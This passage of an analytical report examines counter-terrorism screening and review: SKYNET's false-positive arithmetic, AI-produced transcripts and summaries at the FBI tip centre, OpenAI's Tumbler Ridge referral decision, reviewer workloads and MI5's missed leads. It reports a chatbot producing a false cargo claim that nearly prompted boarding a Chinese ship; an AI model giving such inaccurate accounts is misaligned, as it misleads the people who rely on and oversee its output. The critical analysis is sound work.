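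In November 2019, GAO found that the TSA could not adequately measure whether its screening rules were effective and recommended that it look for more data. A year later, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the TSA had not set performance goals or measures for Quiet Skies and had not always followed its own guidance. The TSA could count the people it had screened, but the count did not show whether they posed a greater risk than other passengers.

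A blind comparison could have tested whether the rules were useful. Reviewers could have examined the travellers the rules flagged and a random group from the same flights in the same way, without knowing who belonged to which group. If the checks had produced useful intelligence equally often in both groups, the rules would have had no value. Terrorists are too rare for such a test to count them directly, but useful contacts or false documents might have been common enough to count.

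Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the program in June 2025. She said it had cost about $200 million a year without stopping a single terrorist attack, and accused the Biden administration of using it against political opponents. One well-known critic was Tulsi Gabbard, a former member of Congress who said in summer 2024 that air marshals were following her. She became director of national intelligence in 2025.

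The audits are a better argument against Quiet Skies than the fact that it foiled no attacks, because attacks on American aircraft are so rare that even good rules might not have stopped one in those years. The accusation of political bias is harder to assess. A rule about travel or contacts can flag a politician without anyone targeting her, but the rules were secret, so outsiders could not check whether this had happened.

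### SKYNET and the search for couriers

The NSA's SKYNET program looked for people in Pakistan whose phone use resembled that of al-Qaeda couriers. In May 2015 The Intercept published 2012 slides about the program that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The software used data from about 55 million phones to find patterns such as frequent changes of SIM card, phones that only received calls, and trips between certain cities. It then combined many simple decision rules into a single score.

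Ahmad Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad office, received one of the highest scores. A slide described him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and regularly met militants as a journalist, so his travel and calls could easily have resembled a courier's. The software may have measured his behaviour correctly, but reviewers needed to know about his work to interpret it, and they could have learned about that by looking up his name.

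The slides give two false positive rates, both at a setting where the software missed half the couriers. The first is 0.18%. After the NSA added more training data, the rate fell to 0.008%. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, but the following table assumes 100 among 55 million phone users:

| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Couriers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Odds for each person flagged |
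|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.18% | 278 | 50 | 99,000 | 1 to 1,980 |
| 0.008% | 6,250 | 50 | 4,400 | 1 to 88 |

The improved version would have been a very strong filter, but 98 or 99 of every 100 people it flagged would still have been innocent. Both rates are also uncertain. The NSA had only seven known couriers, according to a February 2016 article in Ars Technica by Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup. It trained the software on six and tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 other people. A miss rate of half is therefore based on three or four people, and all seven may have belonged to the same network and used similar methods. In the article, the statistician Patrick Ball called the agency's claims about the results ridiculously optimistic.

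The headline of the Ars Technica article went further and suggested that the program might be killing thousands of innocent people. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that there was no evidence of this. The slides describe a search for couriers, who would be worth following to find al-Qaeda's commanders. The slides do not say that a high score was enough to order a strike. American drone strikes in Pakistan had peaked in 2010, two years before the slides.

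Yee repeats the claim that the CIA used SKYNET's scores in its drone strikes. The slides alone do not establish this. In 2018, a federal judge similarly dismissed Zaidan's claim to have his name removed from any list of targets, because a link between SKYNET and such a list was only speculation. But secrecy also prevents anyone from ruling out the link. The United States did carry out "signature strikes", attacking people because of their behaviour without knowing who they were. Odds of 1 to 88 could justify further inquiry, but a strike based on them would be indefensible.

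### Scoring evidence against rival explanations

Intelligence agencies teach their analysts a method for weighing explanations, called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it to counter the habit of settling on one explanation and then looking for evidence that supports it. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, records whether each piece of evidence fits it, and rejects the explanations with the most evidence against them. For the nurse, the table might look like this:

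| Evidence | Joining an armed group | Aid work | Family funeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ticket, cash, booked late | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Aid organisation confirms a contract | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| No known relatives in Turkey | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Pieces of evidence against | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The table shows that the booking, which caused the alert, does not help distinguish between the three explanations. The table sensibly ranks aid work first, but it places a funeral below joining an armed group, even though far more passengers travel to funerals and official records often miss relatives. A simple count ignores the base rate and gives weak evidence the same weight as strong evidence. If the analyst entered the ticket, the cash and the late booking in separate rows, the table would not show that all three might have the same cause.

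Experiments have given the method little support. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published a test in which they randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without it. The analysts who had learned the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The method may also have made the analysts' judgements less consistent and less accurate.

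In a related 2018 experiment by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami, analysts judged how likely it was that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, using statistics on how common certain characteristics were in each tribe. Analysts trained in the method were better at recognising which information was useful, but the untrained analysts' probabilities were slightly more accurate. Many analysts in both groups gave probabilities that did not add up to 100%. When the researchers corrected this and combined the answers of several analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

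In a 2020 experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin compared the method with a step-by-step use of likelihood ratios. Neither made people more accurate or helped them deal with evidence that was not independent. So giving reviewers the formula for likelihood ratios is probably not enough. The agency should work out beforehand which signs tend to occur together and how common the whole combination is, and show the reviewer that figure with the alert.

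These tests did not measure whether the method helps reviewers think of explanations. The researchers supplied the explanations in the tribe experiment, but a reviewer with a real alert has to think of them. Making a list might remind the reviewer of aid work before anyone questions the nurse. An agency could keep the list and drop the scoring. It could also ask several reviewers to judge difficult cases separately, then combine their estimates.

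### Whether "terrorist" is precise enough to measure

All these calculations assume that a real case can be defined. Yee, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, argues that the word "terrorist" is too poorly defined for software to look for terrorists as a class. A review of more than 100 definitions found that violence was about the only element they shared. Governments disagree about whether states can commit terrorism and about what counts as supporting it. The United States has arrested people for intending to give medical help to al-Qaeda members, and a 2014 Saudi law counted calls for atheism as terrorism.

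Software learns what counts as a terrorist from the people who label its examples. If they label everybody who has helped a banned group, it will flag a different kind of person than if they label only those who have planned an attack. Both programs might be accurate by their own definitions, and reviewers could not determine which definition was right by collecting more data. Yee calls this a problem of construct legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept the concept being measured.

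Yee also doubts, on weaker evidence, that the models agree with one another, a test called criterion validity. One study in Yee's comparison reports 95% accuracy and another a false positive rate as high as 21%, but the first predicted which type of weapon attackers would use and the second where attacks would happen, so their results should be expected to differ. A more serious problem is that nearly half the attacks from 2002 to 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, which many researchers use, have no known perpetrator. A model trained only on the other attacks may learn the traits of terrorists who get identified rather than those of terrorists in general.

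The third problem is construct validity, which is whether a model measures what its designers intended. A model can lose validity over time. A model built on examples of people who travelled to Syria may be useless for detecting someone who plans an attack alone at home, even though both count as terrorists.

Yee concludes that agencies should use machine learning at most to identify particular people whom they already consider terrorists. Recognising Osama bin Laden's face, for example, does not require a general theory of terrorism. Yee's limit would allow the searches for names, fingerprints and faces but rule out programs like SKYNET. SKYNET's false positive rate of 0.18% is a problem because the base rate is low. Yee also considers the 0.18% rate very high, but wrongly describes the base rate as "also high".

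The conclusion seems too broad, because a rule does not have to define terrorism in general. "Flew to Gaziantep and crossed the border to join this group" and "carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders" are fairly precise descriptions, and investigators can later find out whether either was true of a particular person. Yee's objection is much stronger against a score meant to measure how likely somebody is to be a terrorist of any kind. A reviewer who receives such a score cannot tell what evidence would confirm or refute it until the agency explains what the software was designed to detect.

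## Checking summaries, scores and warnings written by AI

A reviewer can usually look at the data behind an alert that came from a name match or a pattern rule. But when AI has turned a phone call or a foreign-language message into a transcript, translation, summary or score, the reviewer may be judging the AI's version instead of the original. A mistake in that version looks like something the person said or wrote.

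### How a mistake becomes evidence

Suppose a woman phones a tip line about her cousin. She says he talked about shooting up the train station but was quoting a film, and that he can't get a gun. She adds that last night he asked her for a lift to the station on Friday and wouldn't say why. The "t" in "can't" is hard to hear, so the transcription software writes "can". A second program summarizes the call: "Caller's cousin has talked about shooting up a train station. He can get a gun." A third program gives the tip a high score because it mentions a gun.

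The reviewer now has a transcript, a summary and a score that all suggest an armed threat. Everything about the gun comes from one misheard consonant, so the three are not independent evidence. The summary also leaves out the film, which makes the cousin less alarming, and the lift on Friday, which makes him more alarming. Its two clean sentences give the reviewer no sign that anything is missing, whereas someone listening to a crackling recording can tell that words may be missing.

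Engineers usually measure transcription with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

If the only mistake in the transcript of a 500-word call were writing "can" when the speaker said "can't", the word error rate would be just 0.2%, even though the mistake reverses the speaker's meaning. The formula counts every word equally, so an agency should measure mistakes in names, numbers and negatives separately.

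FBI director Kash Patel says that current AI models translate with 80% accuracy, which lets linguists concentrate on the other 20%, according to the Washington Examiner. It is unclear whether he means 80% of words, sentences or whole documents. If he means sentences, and mistakes are independent, a ten-sentence message has only about an 11% chance of being entirely correct (0.8¹⁰). The linguists also need to know which 20% is wrong. Software can mark low-confidence passages, but it may leave other mistakes unmarked.

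Language models can also hallucinate, or invent statements. Fortune (2024) reported that Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, compared them to a "crazy, drunk friend" who can be insightful but also makes things up. Thousands of American intelligence analysts were already using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of unclassified material. Notes that point to a source help a reviewer check what a summary includes, but they don't help the reviewer find facts it leaves out.

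### The FBI's tip centre

The FBI's National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia takes tips from the public about all kinds of crime, including terrorism. In October 2024 Jacqueline Maguire, then the bureau's chief AI officer, said that the centre received 4,000 to 5,000 calls and emails a day, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. AI analysed the calls and flagged possible signs of danger, which helped the reviewer decide what was urgent. Maguire said that the FBI continued to "have a human assess every tip".

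The software also picked out tips that reviewers seemed to have handled differently from similar ones. This can catch one reviewer's lapse, but not a mistake that all the reviewers make, because they will have handled the similar tips the same wrong way.

In a 2026 opinion article for Fox News, *We brought the FBI out of the past*, Patel describes a process in which AI does more of the writing. The software transcribes and summarises calls, assigns the "lead value" that ranks each tip, and searches for related complaints that are still open.

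The search for related complaints could be the most useful step, because two vague tips about the same man may be worrying when read together. But the reviewer has to check that both tips are about the same man and that they come from different people, since a second call from the same frightened relative doesn't confirm the first.

In May 2026 Patel told the broadcaster Sean Hannity that people alone "would never sift through them all". His statement and Maguire's seem contradictory but could both be true, depending on what it means to assess a tip. Assessing 4,500 tips would take 750 hours of work a day at ten minutes each, or 75 hours at one minute each, but a minute is only long enough to read a short summary and glance at the score. Neither statement makes clear whether a reviewer has to listen to the recording, and Patel's account doesn't establish that somebody still looks at every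 tip with a low score.

### Successes without error rates

Patel credits the tip process with stopping a mass shooting at a North Carolina preschool. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks* (2026) reports that he also said the FBI prevented a school shooting in New York after a tip from private-sector partners. By September the claim covered North Carolina and about half a dozen other states, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How Is the FBI Using AI to Prevent School Shootings?*, an article on an entertainment news site. Patel also said he had increased the FBI's use of AI by 605%.

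The 605% figure measures how much the bureau uses AI, not how well the AI works. The stopped attacks come closer to showing that it works, but in each case someone had already sent the FBI a tip. The software deserves credit only if a reviewer working without it would have reached the tip too late, and Patel has not given the times needed to determine that.

Comparison with the years before Patel would not be straightforward either. He told Hannity that the FBI had never used AI until he arrived, although Maguire had described its use at the tip centre months earlier. In his article he made the milder claim that AI had played "almost zero role".

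Patel's account gives no error rate for the transcripts, summaries or scores. The FBI could measure all three without revealing any case. For the transcripts and summaries, staff could listen to a random sample of calls and count the false statements and important omissions. For the scores, they could give reviewers a mix of high-scoring and low-scoring tips without the scores and ask which deserved further inquiry. If the reviewers picked many low-scoring tips, the software would be ranking real leads too low.

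### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes a much more dangerous mistake. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report was not a terrorism alert, but a mistake in one could spread the same way.

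An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to relying on documents in this format.

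Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and they stopped the operation. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits more experienced analysts with the discovery, a detail missing from other accounts. It is unclear what prompted the closer look, and if it was one person's hunch, the military was lucky to catch the error.

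The story rests on four anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported. One source said the report had "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* is more cautious, saying a boarding would probably have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

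Commanders could have reread the report many times without finding the mistake, because a false statement about cargo can be clear, detailed and consistent with the rest of the report. Somebody had to check the statement against the original intelligence, ideally before the analyst sent the report, when comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest would have delayed only the analyst.

CNN's sources said similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and that the government had no single standard for checking what AI produces. Some also described pressure to work faster and thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*.

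### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

Some warnings now start inside AI companies, which monitor what people write to their chatbots. Canadian police said that an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Six of them died at a school. The motive was unclear, so the attack was not established as terrorism, but OpenAI's rules against violence also cover terrorism.

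OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), a letter from the company's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, gives the company's explanation. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

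OpenAI said it had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* summarises a more detailed Wall Street Journal report, which said that Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Some employees wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it.

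OpenAI's descriptions of its review process have changed since then:

| Date of statement | Who reviews flagged conversations | When OpenAI tells the police |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A small team trained on the company's rules | It "may" do so if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others |
| February 2026 | Reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases | When there is an imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing |
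| April 2026 | Trained reviewers, with a deeper investigation of the most serious cases and the same expert help | It does so when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others |

The August 2025 row comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the ban. The February row comes from O'Leary's letter, and the last from OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). According to the April statement, reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal without determining what the person meant. They can dismiss the case, treat it as low priority, act against the account or pass it on for investigation.

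O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria several months before the letter and would report the June account under the new ones. Global News asked the company for the exact date of the change but got no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). It is also easy to say after the shooting that the account would be reported. A fairer test would mix the old conversation with others from the same month and have reviewers who did not recognise it apply the new criteria. It would also show how many harmless users those criteria would report.

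The criteria still include the word "imminent", but the shooting took place eight months after the ban, and few people would call an attack that far away imminent. Perhaps reviewers would now infer a more immediate danger from the same messages, but outsiders can't check this. As of late February 2026, OpenAI had not shown the conversations to the public or the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

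The reviewers at OpenAI had an advantage over someone who reads only a summary, because the company held the original messages. But they could not learn from the messages that local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. The police did not know about the messages. A referral would have given the police both pieces of information, although it might not have prevented the shooting. But a lower threshold for referrals would also send more officers to the homes of people who were writing fiction or venting their anger.

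The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. After police released Van Rootselaar's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and shared it with the police. The company promised to improve that system, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, replied that he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out these promises.

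Courts may establish more about why OpenAI did not alert the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to do so. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). If the allegation about the global affairs team is true, better software or closer reading would not have helped, because people recognised the danger and were overruled. If OpenAI's account is right, the problem was the threshold for alerting the police.

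### Going back to the original

A reviewer who receives an AI summary should first open the original, whether it is a recording, a message in a foreign language or a ship's manifest. For a phone call, the original is the audio, not a transcript. For a translation, a linguist should check it against the foreign text, starting with the sentences that matter most to the decision.

The next step is to trace each claim in the summary to the passage it came from. The reviewer also has to go through the rest of the original for anything the summary omitted. For the call about the cousin, the result might look like this:

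| Summary | Recording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He has talked about shooting up a train station | He said it while quoting a film | True but misleading |
| He can get a gun | He can't get a gun | False |
| No mention | He wants a lift to the station on Friday and won't say why | Omitted |

A reviewer who checked only the two claims in the summary would probably close the tip, because one is false and the other seems harmless. But the request for a lift is a reason to call the woman back. She may be wrong about the gun, and she may have only her cousin's word that he was quoting a film.

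A score is harder to trace because it is a single number. The agency can show which details raised it, and the reviewer can check those details. If a detail is wrong, somebody should correct the transcript and run the scoring program again. Otherwise the cousin's tip will keep a high score because of a gun that the caller never said he could get.

Listening to every call in full would take much of the time the software is meant to save. A sensible minimum is for reviewers to open the original before anyone questions, searches or arrests a person, and before closing a tip about a serious threat. For the remaining tips, random checks can at least show how often the summaries are wrong.

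Finally, the reviewer should record what they checked, and this note should stay with the summary when it goes to another agency. "Reviewed by an analyst" is too vague, because the analyst might only have corrected the spelling. A useful note on the cousin's tip would be: "Listened to the whole call. Caller says he can't get a gun; not yet checked against firearms records. Film quotation unconfirmed. Friday request missing from AI summary; call her back today."

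## Workload, and real leads that were closed or left waiting

Reviewers in a busy office may not have time to listen to a full recording or look for an innocent explanation. If they hurry, they may close a real lead too soon, but if they take the time each alert needs, another real lead may still be waiting when the attack happens.

### How delays grow

An office's load is the share of its reviewers' time that incoming alerts take up:

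load = alerts arriving × time per alert / reviewers' available time

If 30 alerts arrive in a day, each takes ten minutes and the reviewers have 400 minutes between them, the load is 300/400, or 0.75. While the load is above 1, the backlog grows. Alerts also wait when the load is below 1, because they arrive unevenly. Three may come at once after a quiet hour, and the reviewers can't use the time they had free in that hour to review them.

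A standard model describes a single reviewer who receives alerts at random and takes longer over some than others:

average wait = time per alert × load / (1 − load)

With an average of ten minutes per alert, the waits are:

| Load | Average wait before review |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 95% | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 16.5 hours |

When the load rises from 90% to 99%, the number of alerts grows by only a tenth, but the wait becomes eleven times as long. A manager who sees reviewers idle for a tenth of the day may think the office is overstaffed, but that idle time keeps the queue short.

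Alerts wait much less when reviewers share a queue. With ten reviewers sharing one, the average wait is about seven minutes at a load of 90% and about an hour and a half at 99%. Waits are longer when each reviewer has a separate queue, because one may be overwhelmed while another has nothing to do.

### The load on Germany's passenger unit

The German passenger unit had about 247,000 cases to review in 2025. According to the Bundestag reply, it has 100 posts in two sections, all filled. If everyone in those posts reviewed cases, each person would handle about 2,470 a year, or about 11 a day over 220 working days.

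Some of these staff presumably manage the unit or maintain its pattern rules. The unit also received 7,120 requests in 2025 to search stored passenger data, and each request had to be checked before anyone answered it. The government did not say how long a review takes or how many people do them. The following table assumes that each reviewer has six hours a day for reviews:

| Time per case | Load with 100 reviewers | Load with 60 reviewers |
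|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 31% | 52% |
| 20 minutes | 62% | 104% |
| 30 minutes | 94% | 156% |

Yearly averages also don't show seasonal changes in traffic. The system processed 37,795 flights within the EU in January and 62,363 in August. From May to October, the monthly number was about 18% above the year's monthly average. If cases followed the same pattern, a unit with an average load of 90% would have had a load of about 106% for those six months. By the end of October, it would have had about 8,000 cases waiting, or eleven days' work.

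Passenger alerts need faster review. Airlines send the data a day or two before departure and again when boarding ends, so a reviewer may have only hours before the passenger lands and leaves the airport.

The government says the unit reviewed every case, but the totals don't show whether it had plenty of spare capacity or its staff spent less time on each case in summer. An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers are rushing should compare how often they dismiss alerts, and how often they are wrong, in quiet and busy weeks.

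### When an alert deserves further inquiry

A simple rule tells a reviewer when to look further:

p × h > c

Here p is the probability that the threat is real, c is the cost of an inquiry, and h is the harm that the inquiry could prevent, which is smaller than the harm of an attack because the inquiry might fail.

The quantities must be in the same unit to be compared. Suppose an agency would spend 10,000 hours of staff time to stop one attack, and a short inquiry would stop a real attacker one time in five. Then h is 2,000 hours. If the inquiry takes ten hours, it is worthwhile if p is above 10/2,000, or 0.5%. That is about the probability that a passenger flagged by the Gaziantep rule was a recruit.

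Now suppose the agency receives 40 leads in a month, and each would take ten hours:

| Leads | Probability that each is real | Value of each inquiry (p × h) | Time needed for all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10% | 200 hours | 20 hours |
| 8 | 2% | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| 30 | 0.7% | 14 hours | 300 hours |

All 40 leads are above the threshold, so an agency with 400 hours to spare should look into every one. An agency with 100 hours can look into only ten. If it picks one of the weakest leads, it has to drop one whose inquiry is worth 40 hours. An inquiry therefore has to be worth at least 40 hours instead of ten hours, and the practical threshold rises from 0.5% to 2%.

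The 30 leads the agency drops would include about five real threats every two years. Nobody has judged the dropped leads harmless, so the agency should note in each file that it closed the lead for lack of staff. Otherwise a later reviewer may read the closure as evidence of innocence.

Surveillance intrudes on the person under inquiry and on everyone they talk to, so even an agency with unlimited staff would have reason to leave very weak leads alone. In practice, the probabilities are rough guesses, so the rule is more useful for comparing leads than for deciding a single case by exact calculation.

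### British cases that waited

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, ranks its investigations from Priority 1, for credible intelligence about an attack, to Priority 4, for people who were once dangerous and might become so again. David Anderson, a barrister who had previously reviewed Britain's terrorism laws for the government, checked the internal reviews that MI5 and the police carried out after four attacks in 2017. He reports in *Attacks in London and Manchester* (Anderson, 2017) that MI5 had about 3,000 active "subjects of interest" and more than 20,000 whose files it had closed.

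Khuram Butt, the leader of the three men who killed eight people around London Bridge on June 3, 2017, was an active subject. MI5 had begun investigating him in mid-2015 because of information that he wanted to carry out an attack. It suspended the investigation from February to April 2016, when the attack on the Bataclan concert hall in Paris had stretched its staff. It suspended it again on March 21, 2017, because it had so many Priority 1 cases. During a suspension, investigators take no active steps and do not regularly review new intelligence, although in 2017 they still gathered and analysed some.

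MI5 resumed the investigation on May 5, four weeks before the attack, but did not discover the plot. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament concludes in *The 2017 Attacks* (2018) that the suspension probably had no direct effect on Butt's ability to attack. More staff might have helped, but Butt carefully hid what he was doing.

An Italian request for information about Youssef Zaghba, one of Butt's accomplices, waited in several queues. Zaghba had told officials at Bologna airport in March 2016 that he was going to Istanbul to be a terrorist, then corrected himself to "tourist". In April, Italy asked Britain whether it knew anything about him. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, took 49 days to translate the request, partly because it had no full-time translator, and MI5 received it six days later. It arrived in the wrong MI5 mailbox, according to Anderson, and MI5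 has no record of a reply. MI5 had nothing on Zaghba at the time, so a prompt answer would have told the Italians little. But the request might have led someone in Britain to take an interest in him.

Low-priority leads had waited too long before. Michael Adebowale was one of the two men who murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in London in 2013. Before the murder, MI5 had taken three months to identify him from a lead and then did nothing for another five months. The parliamentary committee called this delay unacceptable in 2014 and asked MI5 to set deadlines for such cases. Deadlines would stop weak leads from waiting indefinitely behind stronger ones, but without more staff they would also delay some of the stronger leads.

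### Salman Abedi's closed file

On May 22, 2017, Salman Abedi, a 22-year-old born in Manchester to Libyan parents, exploded a bomb in the foyer of the Manchester Arena at the end of a concert by the singer Ariana Grande. He killed 22 people. MI5 had come across him several times:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2010 | MI5 sees Abedi with the subject of a low-priority investigation |
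| Early 2014 | It opens a file on him, thinking he may be a man seen acting suspiciously with another subject |
| July 2014 | It establishes that he was not that man and closes the file as low risk |
| From mid-2015 | It receives several reports that mention him, including his support for Islamic State |
| October 2015 | It reopens the file over a supposed contact with an Islamic State figure in Libya, then closes it the same day because the contact was indirect |
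| Early 2017 | It receives two pieces of intelligence about him and does not open an investigation |
| March 3, 2017 | An automated review of closed files picks out his name |
| April 15 to May 18, 2017 | He is in Libya |
| May 8, 2017 | Staff put him forward for possible further checks |
| May 22, 2017 | He carries out the attack |
| May 31, 2017 | Date set for the meeting to discuss his case |

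Anderson dates the first investigation of Abedi to January 2014, while the committee says he became a subject in March. ITV News' *Details of MI5 file on Manchester Arena bomber revealed to inquiry* (2020) reports that MI5 had linked him to six of its subjects over the years and he had twice visited a terrorist in prison.

According to MI5's internal review, the 2014 decision to close the file was sound because the reason for opening it had disappeared. The later contacts are harder to judge because each was weak. Together they could have been strong evidence only if they were independent, and one friendship could explain several of them. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament found no clear sign that MI5 had considered the contacts together, although the Committee had urged it to do so in 2014.

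MI5 could also have placed an alert on Abedi's travel, which would have allowed police to stop, question and search him at the airport when he returned from Libya four days before the bombing. MI5 told the committee that it should have done this but did not think it would have made a difference in so short a time. The committee replied that an alert would at least have given investigators more of an opportunity.

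### The dispute over the two pieces of intelligence

The government has not revealed what MI5 learned in early 2017. Anderson says officers thought at the time that the intelligence concerned ordinary crime or something innocent, but that in retrospect it was highly relevant to the attack. MI5's internal review called the decision not to reopen the investigation "finely-balanced" and "understandable". A senior officer known as Witness J later presented MI5's position to the public inquiry into the bombing. Arab News' *MI5 dismissed two lots of intelligence ahead of Manchester Arena bombing* reports that MI5 said it had assessed the intelligence as "non-terrorist criminality".

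The inquiry's chairman, the retired judge Sir John Saunders, also questioned MI5 officers in closed hearings. The Irish Examiner's *Manchester Arena bombing ‘might have been prevented’, inquiry finds* reports that he concluded MI5's account did not give an "accurate picture". MI5 staff had thought that one piece of intelligence might matter to national security. An officer had thought that the other might point to a pressing threat, but did not discuss it with colleagues straight away or write a report the same day. Saunders found that MI5 missed the chance to take a potentially important step in investigating Abedi because of this delay.

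MI5 did not pass either piece of intelligence to the counter-terrorism police. If MI5 had used the intelligence to investigate Abedi, officers could have followed him from Manchester Airport to a parked car where he had stored the parts of his bomb, according to The Independent.

The difference between the two accounts probably comes from how each reviewer worked. Anderson and an assistant compared MI5's internal reviews with the original documents, and he attended its meetings, but he did not interview the officers who made the decisions. In the third volume of the Manchester Arena Inquiry report, Saunders wrote that internal reviews and corporate representatives were not enough in this case, and that Anderson had not seen or heard everything that Saunders had. A document may record only that an officer took no action, so a reviewer has to ask the officer whether he was worried.

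Views on whether MI5 could have stopped the attack are closer than they first appear. MI5 thought success unlikely in its internal review, and Anderson declined to give an opinion because the matter was so uncertain. According to *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3* (2023), a summary by barristers at Garden Court North Chambers, Saunders found a "significant missed opportunity" but could not say, even on the balance of probabilities, whether taking it would have prevented the attack. He did see "a realistic possibility" that MI5 could have obtained intelligence that might have led to the attack's prevention.

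An event can be unlikely and still a realistic possibility. British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" to mean a chance of roughly 40 to 50%, though a judge may use the words more loosely. In MI5's *Response to Manchester Arena Inquiry report* (2023), Director General Ken McCallum apologised for not preventing the attack and spoke of a "slim chance", which sounds much lower. If a short investigation has even a 10% chance of saving 22 lives, it is easily worth the staff time.

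A heavy workload may help explain why the officer's report was late. MI5's team for north-west England declared an "amber" period of stress in the month before the bombing, according to Counter-IED Report's *UK*. Channel 4 News' *MI5 knew about Manchester Arena bombers support for ISIS before attack* reports that one officer had worried that "something could potentially get through". But the officer who waited before writing the report had already noticed the possible threat, and telling a colleague would have taken only a minute.

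### An automated review that worked too slowly

The software did better than the people in this case. In 2015 MI5 introduced a process, which the committee calls CLEMATIS, to search data for signs that people with closed files were becoming active again. Staff review the names it picks out and propose some for a further set of basic checks called DAFFODIL. If the checks raise concerns, MI5 treats the result as a new lead.

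CLEMATIS flagged Abedi on March 3. Staff then ran more searches and concluded that he was abroad, probably in Libya. They took 66 days to put him forward for DAFFODIL, and the meeting to decide on this was set for 23 days later. The bombing came before that meeting, 80 days after the software had flagged him. MI5 told the committee that the plot had moved faster than the process.

An earlier meeting might not have been enough to stop the attack, because it would only have decided whether to begin the basic checks. MI5 would have opened a full investigation only if those checks had found something alarming. The whole process probably needed to start weeks earlier and take days instead of months. Speed matters particularly for this kind of alert, because software that looks for people becoming active again is most useful just before they act.

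The precision of CLEMATIS also cannot be determined. Anderson says that it picked out a small number of people from more than 20,000, but the government removed the number from the committee's public report. Staff could have examined ten names in a week, but if there were several hundred, a three-month wait would be easier to understand and Abedi's presence on the list would be less impressive.

Anderson (2019) reports in *2017 terrorist attacks MI5 and CTP reviews implementation stock-take* that by early 2019 MI5 had changed how it handled closed files. A file no longer closes automatically when its investigation ends. MI5 and the police first check whether they have taken all reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Reviewers now assess all new intelligence about people with closed files, whereas unsolicited reports about them could previously go unread. Better searches had led MI5 to reopen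 some investigations.

These changes create more work. Anderson warns that people who triage leads from closed files are not available for priority investigations, and that some of those investigations will now stay open longer. He could not say whether the extra leads were good enough to justify taking staff from other work. When MI5 summarised the benefits, it did not estimate what it had given up to achieve them. Completed attacks are too rare to settle the question, because a year without one may be due to luck.

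### FBI assessments that agents closed too soon

The FBI calls its lightest form of terrorism inquiry an assessment. Agents can open one to check a tip without evidence of a crime. They may search databases and interview people but not tap a telephone. If they find nothing that justifies a full investigation, they close the assessment.

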